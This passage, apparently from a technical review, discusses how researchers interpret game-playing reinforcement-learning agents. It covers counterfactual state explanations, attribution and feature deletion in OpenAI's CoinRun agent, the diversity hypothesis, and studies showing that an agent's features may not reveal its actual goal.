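Choosing frames from recordings avoids these problems. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to find the few frames in a recorded game that best predict its final return, and tests it on Pong and Seaquest. But this approach can only show situations the agent has already been in.

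### The smallest change that alters an action

Generative models can also show what would have to be different in a frame for the agent to act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna et al., 2021) defines a counterfactual state as a frame with a minimal change that makes the agent choose action $a'$ instead of $a$. In one of its Space Invaders examples, removing an alien changes the agent's move from left to right.

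The method has two parts. In the first, an encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. A competing network is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The generator therefore has to use the action probabilities to draw anything related to the action.

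The second part finds new action probabilities. It compresses the activations of the agent's last hidden layer into a code $z_0$ and searches for a nearby code $z$ that minimizes

$$\|z - z_0\|^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big)$$

where $\pi(z,a')$ is the probability of the desired action. Raising this probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the search accepts the change if it adds less than that to the squared distance. The generator then draws a frame from the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

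Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate how real the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real Space Invaders frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and pictures from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference of nearly a point between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that they look the same. Some pictures showed impossible situations, such as a Seaquest frame with the player's submarine in two places.

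In the main study, 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship, but both agents scored about the same. Half the participants saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. The table shows how many in each group identified the faulty agent.

| Explanation | After watching videos | After seeing the explanation |
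|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Similar recorded frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

With counterfactual states, 60% of the participants also named the exact fault, which none had done from the videos. Recorded frames did not help, and may have confused people because even 25 million frames didn't always include a close match.

The study is good evidence that these pictures can reveal an object the agent doesn't see. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactual states, and participants only had to notice this. However, the researchers used a different training setting for the faulty agent's generator to make the changes easier to see, so the agents were not the only source of difference between the two sets of pictures.

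### Do the pictures change the action?

The generator never learns from the agent's reaction to the finished picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, therefore showed the pictures to the agents and counted how often they chose the requested action. They also tested their own method, which treats frames that lead to different actions as different styles of image, and trains a network to translate between the styles. The pictures succeeded at these rates:

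| Agent | Number of actions | Original method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal score | 5 | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 5 | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 5 | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 6 | 17% | 53% |

If the requests were spread evenly over the actions, pictures unrelated to the requested action would succeed about 20% of the time with five actions and 17% with six. The original method is therefore close to chance for four of the five agents. The test may make the task harder because it fills all four frames of the agent's input with the same picture, which removes motion, but the newer method did much better under the same conditions.

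It seems surprising that the original pictures helped people so much in Olson and colleagues' study. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which is enough to expose an object the agent can't see. It isn't enough to support a claim such as "the agent would have turned right if the ghost had not been there".

In GANterfactual-RL's own user study, 81 people tried to identify what mattered most to each of the three Pac-Man agents. They averaged 0.80 correct answers out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the original method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. But neither method helped them choose the better agent for a given goal, and people who saw no counterfactuals were at least as satisfied as those who did.

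### Diffusion models and world models

These methods remain uncommon for game-playing agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* finds only five methods that use counterfactual states, and criticizes a Ms. Pac-Man example in which Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactuals to agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari.

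Newer work uses world models, which predict how a game or task will develop. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) runs such a model backwards to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action a user expected. In a user study, this made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure.

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, can produce much sharper pictures than the older generators. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses one to alter only the regions that most influence an image classifier's output. *Look Back* (2026) generates counterfactual frames of Chrome Dino, a game about a running dinosaur, but uses them to train agents rather than to explain their behavior.

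Even when generated images look realistic, one still needs to check how the agent responds to them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that realistic but false frames could cut agents' rewards by more than half.

The best check of generated images comes from robotics. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to edit robot camera images, for example by adding a person near the table. It predicted failures from how far each edited image moved the robot's internal activations from their normal range, then tested these predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve changed conditions. Predicted and actual success rates differed on average by 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height by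 a few centimetres would hurt performance much more than having a person stand nearby.

These robots had learned by imitating people, not from rewards, but a similar check would take little effort in an Atari game. A researcher could recreate a generated state by editing the game's memory, let the game draw it, and compare the agent's Q-values for the generated picture and the game's version.

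## What did the CoinRun agent detect, and did removing those features change its play?

The CoinRun agent's optimized images were only clouds of colour, but another method made the agent easier to interpret. In 2020, OpenAI researchers calculated how much each unit in one of its hidden layers contributed to its value estimate. They grouped the units into a few features and labelled each feature with pieces of real game frames. They then deleted two features from the network's weights and recorded how often the agent died and what killed it.

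### A network designed to be read

The agent sees one image at a time and has no memory, so this version of CoinRun shows the character's horizontal and vertical speed as the shades of two grey squares in the top left corner. The character always appears in the centre. The layouts vary endlessly, but the artwork comes from a fixed set, which *Network Randomization* (2019) lists as 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles.

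The coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, multiplied by 0.999 for each step it takes to get there. A value of 95% could mean certain success in about 51 steps, or a 95% chance of immediate success.

The OpenAI team simplified IMPALA, a network commonly used for Procgen. They cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5 and removed the connections that let information skip layers. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring responses, with a smoother kind of pooling. Cutting layers seemed to help most, because the features that detect objects were then in a single layer instead of spread over several.

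That layer, 2b, is the third of the five. It applies 32 filters, or channels, at every position of a 32-by-32 grid, which gives 32,768 activations per frame. Each position draws on a window of 24 by 24 pixels. The earlier layers seemed to respond mostly to particular arrangements of colour, and the later ones to mixtures of objects that the team couldn't decipher. The results therefore describe the layer that was easiest to interpret, and the network itself was designed to be interpretable.

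### Integrated gradients from a hidden layer

Let $a$ be the activations of layer 2b and $F(a)$ the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. A simple way to divide the value estimate among the activations is to multiply each activation by the derivative of $F$ with respect to it. This can be inaccurate because the derivative may change as the activations grow from zero to their current size.

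For example, let $F(a,b) = ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so that $F = 6$. The derivatives are 3 and 2, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. The scores add up to 12, but they are supposed to add up to the output, which is 6.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline to the actual point. With a baseline of zero, activation $i$ gets

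$$\text{IG}_i(a) = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to (2, 3), the derivatives are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. Their averages over the whole line are 1.5 and 1, so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to 6. In general the scores add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, a property called completeness.

The average also helps where the plain derivative is zero because the function has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, but the average derivative between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in $x$, which is 2, attributes the full increase of 1 to $x$.

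The OpenAI team approximated the integral by evaluating the derivatives at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. For the product $ab$, this gives each factor a score of 3.3, which is 10% too high because the points include the end of the line but not the start. Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 evaluations are typical. Ten are probably enough to find the objects that matter most, but the scores won't add up exactly.

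The case for integrated gradients is partly mathematical. Methods that integrate derivatives along some path are the only ones that satisfy a short list of conditions, including completeness, and the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where reasonable methods disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

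The method also requires a choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero, such as a black image for a classifier. The OpenAI team used zero activations, for which the network's output was of the same order as its average value estimate. Suppose that $F(0)$ were 85% and the current value 95%. The attributions would then add up to 10 percentage points and explain only the difference between this frame's value and the baseline's. The team called positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news". The scaled-down activations between the baseline and the current frame need not match those of any real frame, so the method, like many perturbation methods, relies partly on how the network responds to situations that don't occur in play.

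Applying integrated gradients to a hidden layer also weakens one of the method's guarantees. When it divides an output among pixels, two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. But their hidden layers can be quite different, and a feature found in one network may not exist in the other.

### Grouping channels by what they contribute

Each frame has 32,768 scores, too many to read individually, so the OpenAI team reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). NMF approximates a table of numbers as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The team sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's games and built a table with one row for every position in every frame and one column for each of the 32 channels. With 2,000 frames, the table would have about 2 million rows.

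A tiny table with three channels shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two channels are always in a 2:1 ratio, so NMF merges them into one feature, shown in the first row of the last table. The third channel becomes its own feature. The middle table shows how strongly each feature is present in each row.

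Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the team split the positive and negative parts into separate rows. For example, a row of 3 and −2 becomes one row of 3 and 0 and another of 0 and 2. Positive and negative attributions then share the same set of features.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied NMF to the activations of an image classifier, and suggested factorizing attributions instead when the aim is to explain what caused a particular output. It had to compute new groups of neurons for each image. The CoinRun features come from thousands of frames, so each feature keeps the same definition throughout a game, which made it possible to delete one from the weights.

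Factorizing attributions instead of activations matters most when the number of features is small. A channel can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the value, and factorizing activations would still include that channel. With only four features, factorizing attributions produced one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for enemies or the agent moving right. Enemies leave white trails, so a still image can show their direction. Most features were close to a single channel, so NMF mainly selected the channels that mattered and did little mixing.

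### Labels from game frames

NMF produces a list of 32 weights for each feature but doesn't label it. To find out what a feature detects, the team looked for the frames and positions where it responded most strongly and cut out the surrounding patches. They limited how many patches could come from the same position so that the examples would vary, then wrote the labels by hand.

Some of the labels for the 16 features based on activations were simple, such as "coin" or "step". Others combined unrelated things, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen". A CoinRun frame has a fixed layout, with the speed squares always in the same corner, so one channel can detect different things in different parts of the frame.

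The team therefore made a second kind of picture, showing the strongest example for each position. For the coin feature, the left half was mostly blank because coins never appear there. The feature also responded to the horizontal speed square when it was white, the sign that the character was running right at full speed. The label "coin" is accurate for most of the screen but leaves out the response to speed.

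The patches that activate a feature most strongly can also give a misleading picture of what it usually responds to. For one feature, all of these patches contained buzzsaws, but during play the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. Sampling weak and medium responses as well would have made this easier to notice.

The interface gives each feature a colour and draws its attributions over each frame of the game. In one example frame, the ten largest of the 4,096 combinations of feature and position made up more than 80% of the total attribution. This fits the team's view that the agent relies on simple visual shortcuts.

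### Three deaths and two false alarms

The trained agent failed on about 1 level in 200. The team examined a few of these failures and could usually explain them. In one, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was heading for dropped below the edge of the picture, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it.

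Both failures are consistent with an agent that has no memory and so can't account for objects it no longer sees. The third failure had a different cause. The agent pressed "down", apparently to delay a jump, and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Chance also often contributed to the failures, because the agent samples its actions from probabilities and sometimes draws a bad one.

These explanations are plausible, but the team chose the examples by hand and didn't report how many failures they couldn't explain. The hidden-buzzsaw explanation would be easy to test by replaying the jump without the enemy and checking whether the agent then stays clear of the buzzsaw. This explanation relies at least as much on the video as on the attributions, although the attributions help by showing that the buzzsaw's influence on the value disappears and returns.

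The team used generalized advantage estimation to look for errors in the value estimate more systematically. It measures how much better or worse things went after each step than the critic had predicted. If the value jumps from 95% to 98% for one step and then falls back, that step looks about 3 points worse than expected, even if nothing went wrong in the game. By searching for unusually large differences, the team could find such steps without watching every game.

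The jump from 95% to 98% was one surprise. Attribution showed that it came from a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall and had activated the coin feature. In another frame, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but it accounted for less of the drop.

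The team called these "hallucinations". Both lasted a single step and didn't affect the agent's behaviour. The coin example is fairly convincing, since the shape, its position and the direction of the error all fit. Painting over the shape and checking that the value returned to 95% would have confirmed it. The buzzsaw example is less clear because most features in that frame had both large positive and large negative attributions, which the team couldn't explain.

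### Deleting a feature from the weights

The most important test was to remove features and see how the agent's play changed. If the agent uses a feature to detect buzzsaws, then without that feature it should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before.

Let $v$ be the feature's direction, a list of 32 channel weights. The team removed it from the input to the next convolutional layer with a projection:

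$$P = I - \frac{v v^T}{\|v\|^2}$$

Multiplying activations by $P$ subtracts the part of them that points along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with two channels, if $v = (3, 4)$ and the activations are (7, 1), the part along $v$ is $\frac{3 \times 7 + 4 \times 1}{3^2 + 4^2} = 1$ times $v$, so the result is (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3). A detector for $v$ now gives 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

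The team multiplied $P$ into the next layer's weights once, so the edited network needs no extra step during play. Because the features were close to single channels, the edit is nearly the same as disconnecting one channel from the later layers.

They ran each network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit. They also tested the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

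| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deleting the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the rate for left-moving enemies unchanged. Deleting the enemy feature made fatal collisions with left-moving enemies more common and left the buzzsaw rate unchanged. Each deletion is a control for the other, so general damage to the network can't explain the pattern. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because each feature's label correctly predicted which kind of failure would increase.

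The team found the features by explaining the value estimate, but the jump in collisions after the edits shows that the policy depends on them too.

Collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97 after the edit that was supposed to affect only left-moving ones. The team points out that enemies can change direction, so one the agent failed to notice while it was moving left might turn around before the collision. That could well explain the whole increase, but the deleted feature might also help detect enemies moving right. Checking which way each enemy was moving a second before the collision would help separate these explanations.

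The team also reports that the edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. This is true of the failure rates, except for right-moving enemies, but those rates don't measure whether the edited agent hesitated more or took longer to reach the coin.

### Other ways to detect a buzzsaw

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the agent still finished most levels, and its rate of failure from buzzsaws rose by 31.83 percentage points. The edit raised that rate by 12.39 points, or about 39% as much. Repeating the procedure brought this to about 50%, but the team couldn't go further without harming the agent's other abilities.

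The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in other ways. Some of the information may be in channels that mainly do something else, in which case removing it would damage other skills. The team reported no test with invisible enemies, so it is unclear how much the other edit reduced the agent's ability to detect left-moving enemies.

By this measure, a feature labelled "buzzsaw" in the interface accounts for less than half of the agent's response to buzzsaws, even though the label suggests that it is the network's buzzsaw detector. An auditor who deleted such a feature and found that the agent still avoided the obstacle would be wrong to conclude that the feature was irrelevant, because the backup routes might be good enough.

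Attributions can also have the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it, although a buzzsaw should always lower the value. The team's best guess was that this came from things that tend to occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions fit the training data equally well as long as the coin and the wall always appear together.

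In the second network, the wall's negative attribution would correctly describe the calculation, but it wouldn't mean that the agent dislikes walls. The networks would also behave differently if someone separated the coin from the wall, because a coin alone would add 1 point in the first and 3 in the second. The published agent ignores a coin moved away from the end of the level, as the agents of Langosco and colleagues do, even though its interface shows positive attribution for coins in ordinary levels.

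In unusual frames, much of the attribution can fall outside the chosen features, and the interface shows this part as an extra "residual". NMF weights every sampled frame equally, so rare events have little influence on which features it finds, even though these events are often what a person most wants to explain.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) warns that gradient-based attributions are often poor approximations of the causal effects of a network's parts. The CoinRun edits partly answer this objection because they confirm two of the attributed features by intervention. The evidence for the other features, including the coin feature, comes only from attributions and examples. The edits also don't show how the layers above 2b turn the detection of a buzzsaw into a jump.

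### What happened to the method afterwards

The OpenAI team released the weights of the original and edited networks, models for all 16 Procgen games, and the analysis code, so anyone can rerun the tests. No one seems to have repeated the whole procedure, including the edits, on a newly trained CoinRun agent. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents on CoinRun with Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, but it doesn't repeat the original feature analysis or the edits.

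*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with memory, comes closest to a second test. The researchers trained a network to simulate the game and looked for directions in the agent's memory that corresponded to objects. Whenever the memory moved in the buzzsaw direction, they moved it in the box direction instead. Boxes are safe to land on, and the altered agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. A swap is a more demanding test than a deletion because the researchers must predict what the agent will do, not only what it will fail to do. The draft gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether other behaviour changed.

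Later work on Procgen mazes suggests that the easily interpreted features of CoinRun may not be typical. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarized in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, used a similar five-layer network on Heist, a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. An earlier study of a maze agent whose only goal was a piece of cheese had found channels that tracked the cheese. The Heist agent did not have such a channel for each object.

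To show this, the thesis replayed the same moves through the same maze four times, changing only the object at the end. The same channels responded each time, and their patterns over the course of the game were nearly identical (average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two layers), but the strength of the responses differed. How strongly the channels responded, rather than which ones did, seemed to indicate the object.

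Interventions supported this. In a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The thesis acknowledges that such large shifts may push the network into unnatural states. In a gentler test, setting the activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms made the agent go to the remaining arm every time.

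Deleting one channel from a network like this probably wouldn't stop it from detecting just one object, and NMF would have trouble finding features that can be described in one word. The thesis also covers tests of sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. These did not separate the objects either. Most of the detailed results come from one saved copy of one agent, so they show that a network can work this way but not how common it is.

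*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) changes a maze agent's network so that its convolutional layers can be broken into components directly from the weights, without sampling frames or choosing a baseline. Keeping only the two strongest components for each output channel of the last convolutional layer recovered full performance. This tests whether a small set of parts is sufficient, whereas the CoinRun edits tested whether a single part was needed.

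*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* later applied matrix factorization to the activations of the language models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, using a version that allows some negative numbers. The resulting features were better at steering the models' output than those of sparse autoencoders.

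## Does training on more varied levels make an agent's features easier to interpret?

The OpenAI team could label many of the CoinRun agent's features and suspected that the game's random levels were the reason. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, under which people can usually interpret an agent's features at some level of abstraction, such as colour patterns or whole objects, if the training varied enough at that level, and only if it did.

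### What the hypothesis claims

The "level of abstraction" matters because CoinRun varies only in how its generator arranges a fixed set of objects. The patterns of colour that make up those objects hardly change, and the rules of the game never do. The features the team could interpret were in the layer that detects objects, which is also the level at which the game varies. This match suggested the hypothesis, so it isn't an independent test of it.

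The argument that interpretable features require varied levels is that people can understand a feature only if it has a general meaning, such as "buzzsaw", and training on few levels does little to favor general features. Suppose each level has ten dangerous places, each next to a distinctive piece of background. With 100 levels, an agent could learn when to jump from 1,000 background cues. With 100,000 levels, it would need a million cues, and detecting buzzsaws would be much easier.

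The team makes a weaker claim for the "if" direction, that diverse training leads to interpretable features. Diversity isn't enough by itself, because a feature must also help with the task. Seeing endlessly varied clouds wouldn't train an agent to distinguish between them if the differences didn't affect its task. The team still expects the "if" direction to hold very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

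Retraining the agent with random sprites did not make its optimized images any clearer, which complicates the hypothesis. The team suggested that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires, because the agent could still solve the altered game using visual shortcuts. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure could be blamed on the wrong kind of diversity. A fair test would need a measure of diversity chosen before anyone looks at the features.

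### From 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, the team trained two agents at each of seven level counts, then ran every agent on 10,000 familiar and 10,000 new levels. Two researchers separately scored eight features per agent without being shown how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages, and the last column includes the lowest and highest of the four interpretability scores.

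| Training levels | Success, familiar levels | Success, new levels | Features judged interpretable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

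With 100 training levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent played, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. Its features detected irrelevant background objects.

The overall trend is too large to be noise in the scores. The lowest score for agents trained on at least 10,000 levels (53.75%) is slightly higher than the highest score for agents trained on 3,000 or fewer (52.5%). The individual scores are much less reliable. The two researchers differed by 17 percentage points on average, and for one of the 100-level agents, one gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. All the scores are multiples of 1.25%, whereas eight yes-or-no judgements would give multiples of 12.5%, so the researchers probably graded each feature on a finer scale.

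The team acknowledged several flaws. They could partly guess the number of training levels from the value graphs, which are smoother for agents that have memorized their levels. This is a serious problem because the scoring was subjective. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate a trend. They called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

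Another problem with the scoring rule is that it partly measures memorization, because the researchers marked features down if background objects affected the value estimate. A feature that always detects a certain background shape, and that the agent uses to count its remaining steps, would be easy to describe but would still score badly. Some of the correlation between the score and success on new levels is therefore built in. Scoring only how consistently each feature responds to one kind of object would avoid this.

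Even taken at face value, the interpretability scores don't consistently rise as generalization improves. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 points while the interpretability score fell slightly. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of new levels, but their interpretability score was only 35%. An agent can evidently generalize fairly well with features that people struggle to interpret.

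### Do agents that generalize have interpretable features?

The team's argument starts from the claim that training on more varied levels helps agents cope with new ones. This is well established, and Cobbe and colleagues had already shown it for CoinRun. The team's next claim is that features which generalize are interpretable. It has much less support, and later work on Procgen gives reasons to doubt it.

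The Heist agent described in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* trained on an unlimited supply of levels and mastered the game, yet it mostly distinguished the keys and the gem by how strongly shared channels responded. This looks like a counterexample, but the agent always had to collect the keys in the same order, so a defender of the hypothesis could say that training wasn't diverse in the choice of target. Some first-layer channels also did specialize, with five identifying the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. Whether the agent's features count as interpretable therefore depends on the layer and on whether one accepts a code based on response strength.

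*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) studied networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward rather than play the game. The networks had a low error on test data, but did not adequately represent the relevant features and badly mispredicted the reward in situations unlike their training data. One network predicted a reward of 724 for an image optimized to raise its prediction, although a coin is worth 10 in Procgen. Good performance on new data evidently doesn't guarantee interpretable features. But almost every step in CoinRun gives no reward, so a low average error may be easier to achieve than finishing unfamiliar levels.

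The choice of output may also have affected the OpenAI team's result. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared Procgen agents that use the same layers for the actor and critic to agents that use separate layers for each. The separate actor's layers held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared layers of a PPO agent, and the separate critic's layers held 35% more.

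Garcin and colleagues explain the difference between the actor and the critic with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs information about whether it is defective. The critic predicts all future reward, which also depends on how many parts are left, and that number differs between levels. The OpenAI team found and scored features by their contribution to the value estimate, where memorization may be most visible. In agents with few training levels, features chosen for their effect on the policy might have been easier to interpret. This is uncertain because the actor and critic shared layers in the OpenAI agents, and Garcin and colleagues did not rate interpretability.

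*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun but provides little evidence on whether more varied levels help, because all five of its agents trained on 10 levels. It reports that an agent rewarded for curiosity developed saliency maps focused on platform edges and collectibles, while a DQN's maps stayed diffuse. It also compares "latent" representations, but these come from separate autoencoders trained on the frames each agent saw, so the comparison reflects where the agents went more than what their hidden layers contained. Zhang and colleagues found semantic clusters in Procgen agents, but this doesn't answer the question either, because they added a module that trained the agents to form clusters.

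Since the original experiment, no one seems to have tested the diversity hypothesis directly by varying the number of training levels and scoring the features again. Such a test would not take much work, because the OpenAI team released the agents trained on different numbers of levels. New raters could score the same features without seeing the value graphs, using a rule that doesn't penalize background objects.

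### Do interpretable features reveal the agent's goal?

The moved-coin experiments show why it is unsafe to infer an agent's goal from its features. Even if a feature detects coins and raises the value estimate, the agent may not be pursuing coins.

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, as many as the largest training set in the OpenAI experiment. The agents learned from this variety to survive on new levels, but because the coin was always at the end, they didn't have to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. Varying the coin's position helped, even in only 2% of levels.

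To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps were less conclusive. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

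The actor had learned something different again. When Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agents kept moving right past it in all 114 cases. An agent seeking the states the critic rated highest would have stayed just before the wall or come back. So even a perfect interpretation of the critic's features would have given the wrong goal for the actor.

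### What happened to the coin feature?

The moved-coin study also applied OpenAI's attribution tools to levels with displaced coins. The coin generally no longer received the positive attribution it had in ordinary levels. The researchers then extracted a new set of features from the displaced-coin levels. Ordinary levels had given one clear coin feature, but several of the new features included coins, some mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive.

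Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the OpenAI work, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out several problems with this analysis:

- The displaced-coin levels came from the Procgen version of CoinRun, which lacks the speed squares that the OpenAI agent had trained with, so the coin's position wasn't the only change.
- The researchers used the displaced-coin levels both to choose the features and to measure their attribution. The original coin feature might still have contributed to the value, but too weakly for the method to select it. Choosing the features from ordinary levels would have avoided this.
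- The example patches show only the strongest responses, so coins can dominate them even if the feature gives coins little weight.

Hilton also noted that attribution can drop for two reasons. Suppose a coin normally raises its feature's activation to 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 points to the value, for a contribution of 1 point. If the contribution falls to 0.2 when the coin moves, the activation may have dropped to 0.4, which would mean the network detects the coin less well, or the effect of each unit may have dropped to 0.1, which would mean the network still detects the coin but gives it less value. Hilton suspected a mixture of both.

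The feature labelled "coin" may always have depended partly on the coin's usual surroundings. When the OpenAI agent mistook a background shape for a coin, the shape was next to a wall. The diversity hypothesis would explain such a dependence, since the coin's surroundings at the end of the level varied so little. One could test this by training agents on the same number of levels while varying how often the coin is displaced, then checking whether any agent develops a feature that responds to coins wherever they appear.

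A feature's label can also leave out which property of an object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, a researcher could have labelled a feature that detected the target "yellow line", but that label would not have predicted this choice.

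### Channels that track the cheese

A maze agent provides a more favourable example. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found features related to the agent's goal and used them to change where it went. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent on random mazes with the cheese always within the top right 5-by-5 corner.

In tests where the cheese was not in the corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 games in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and the agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A model that used three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length. This suggests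 that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels seemed to track the cheese. In a test on 200 mazes, replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

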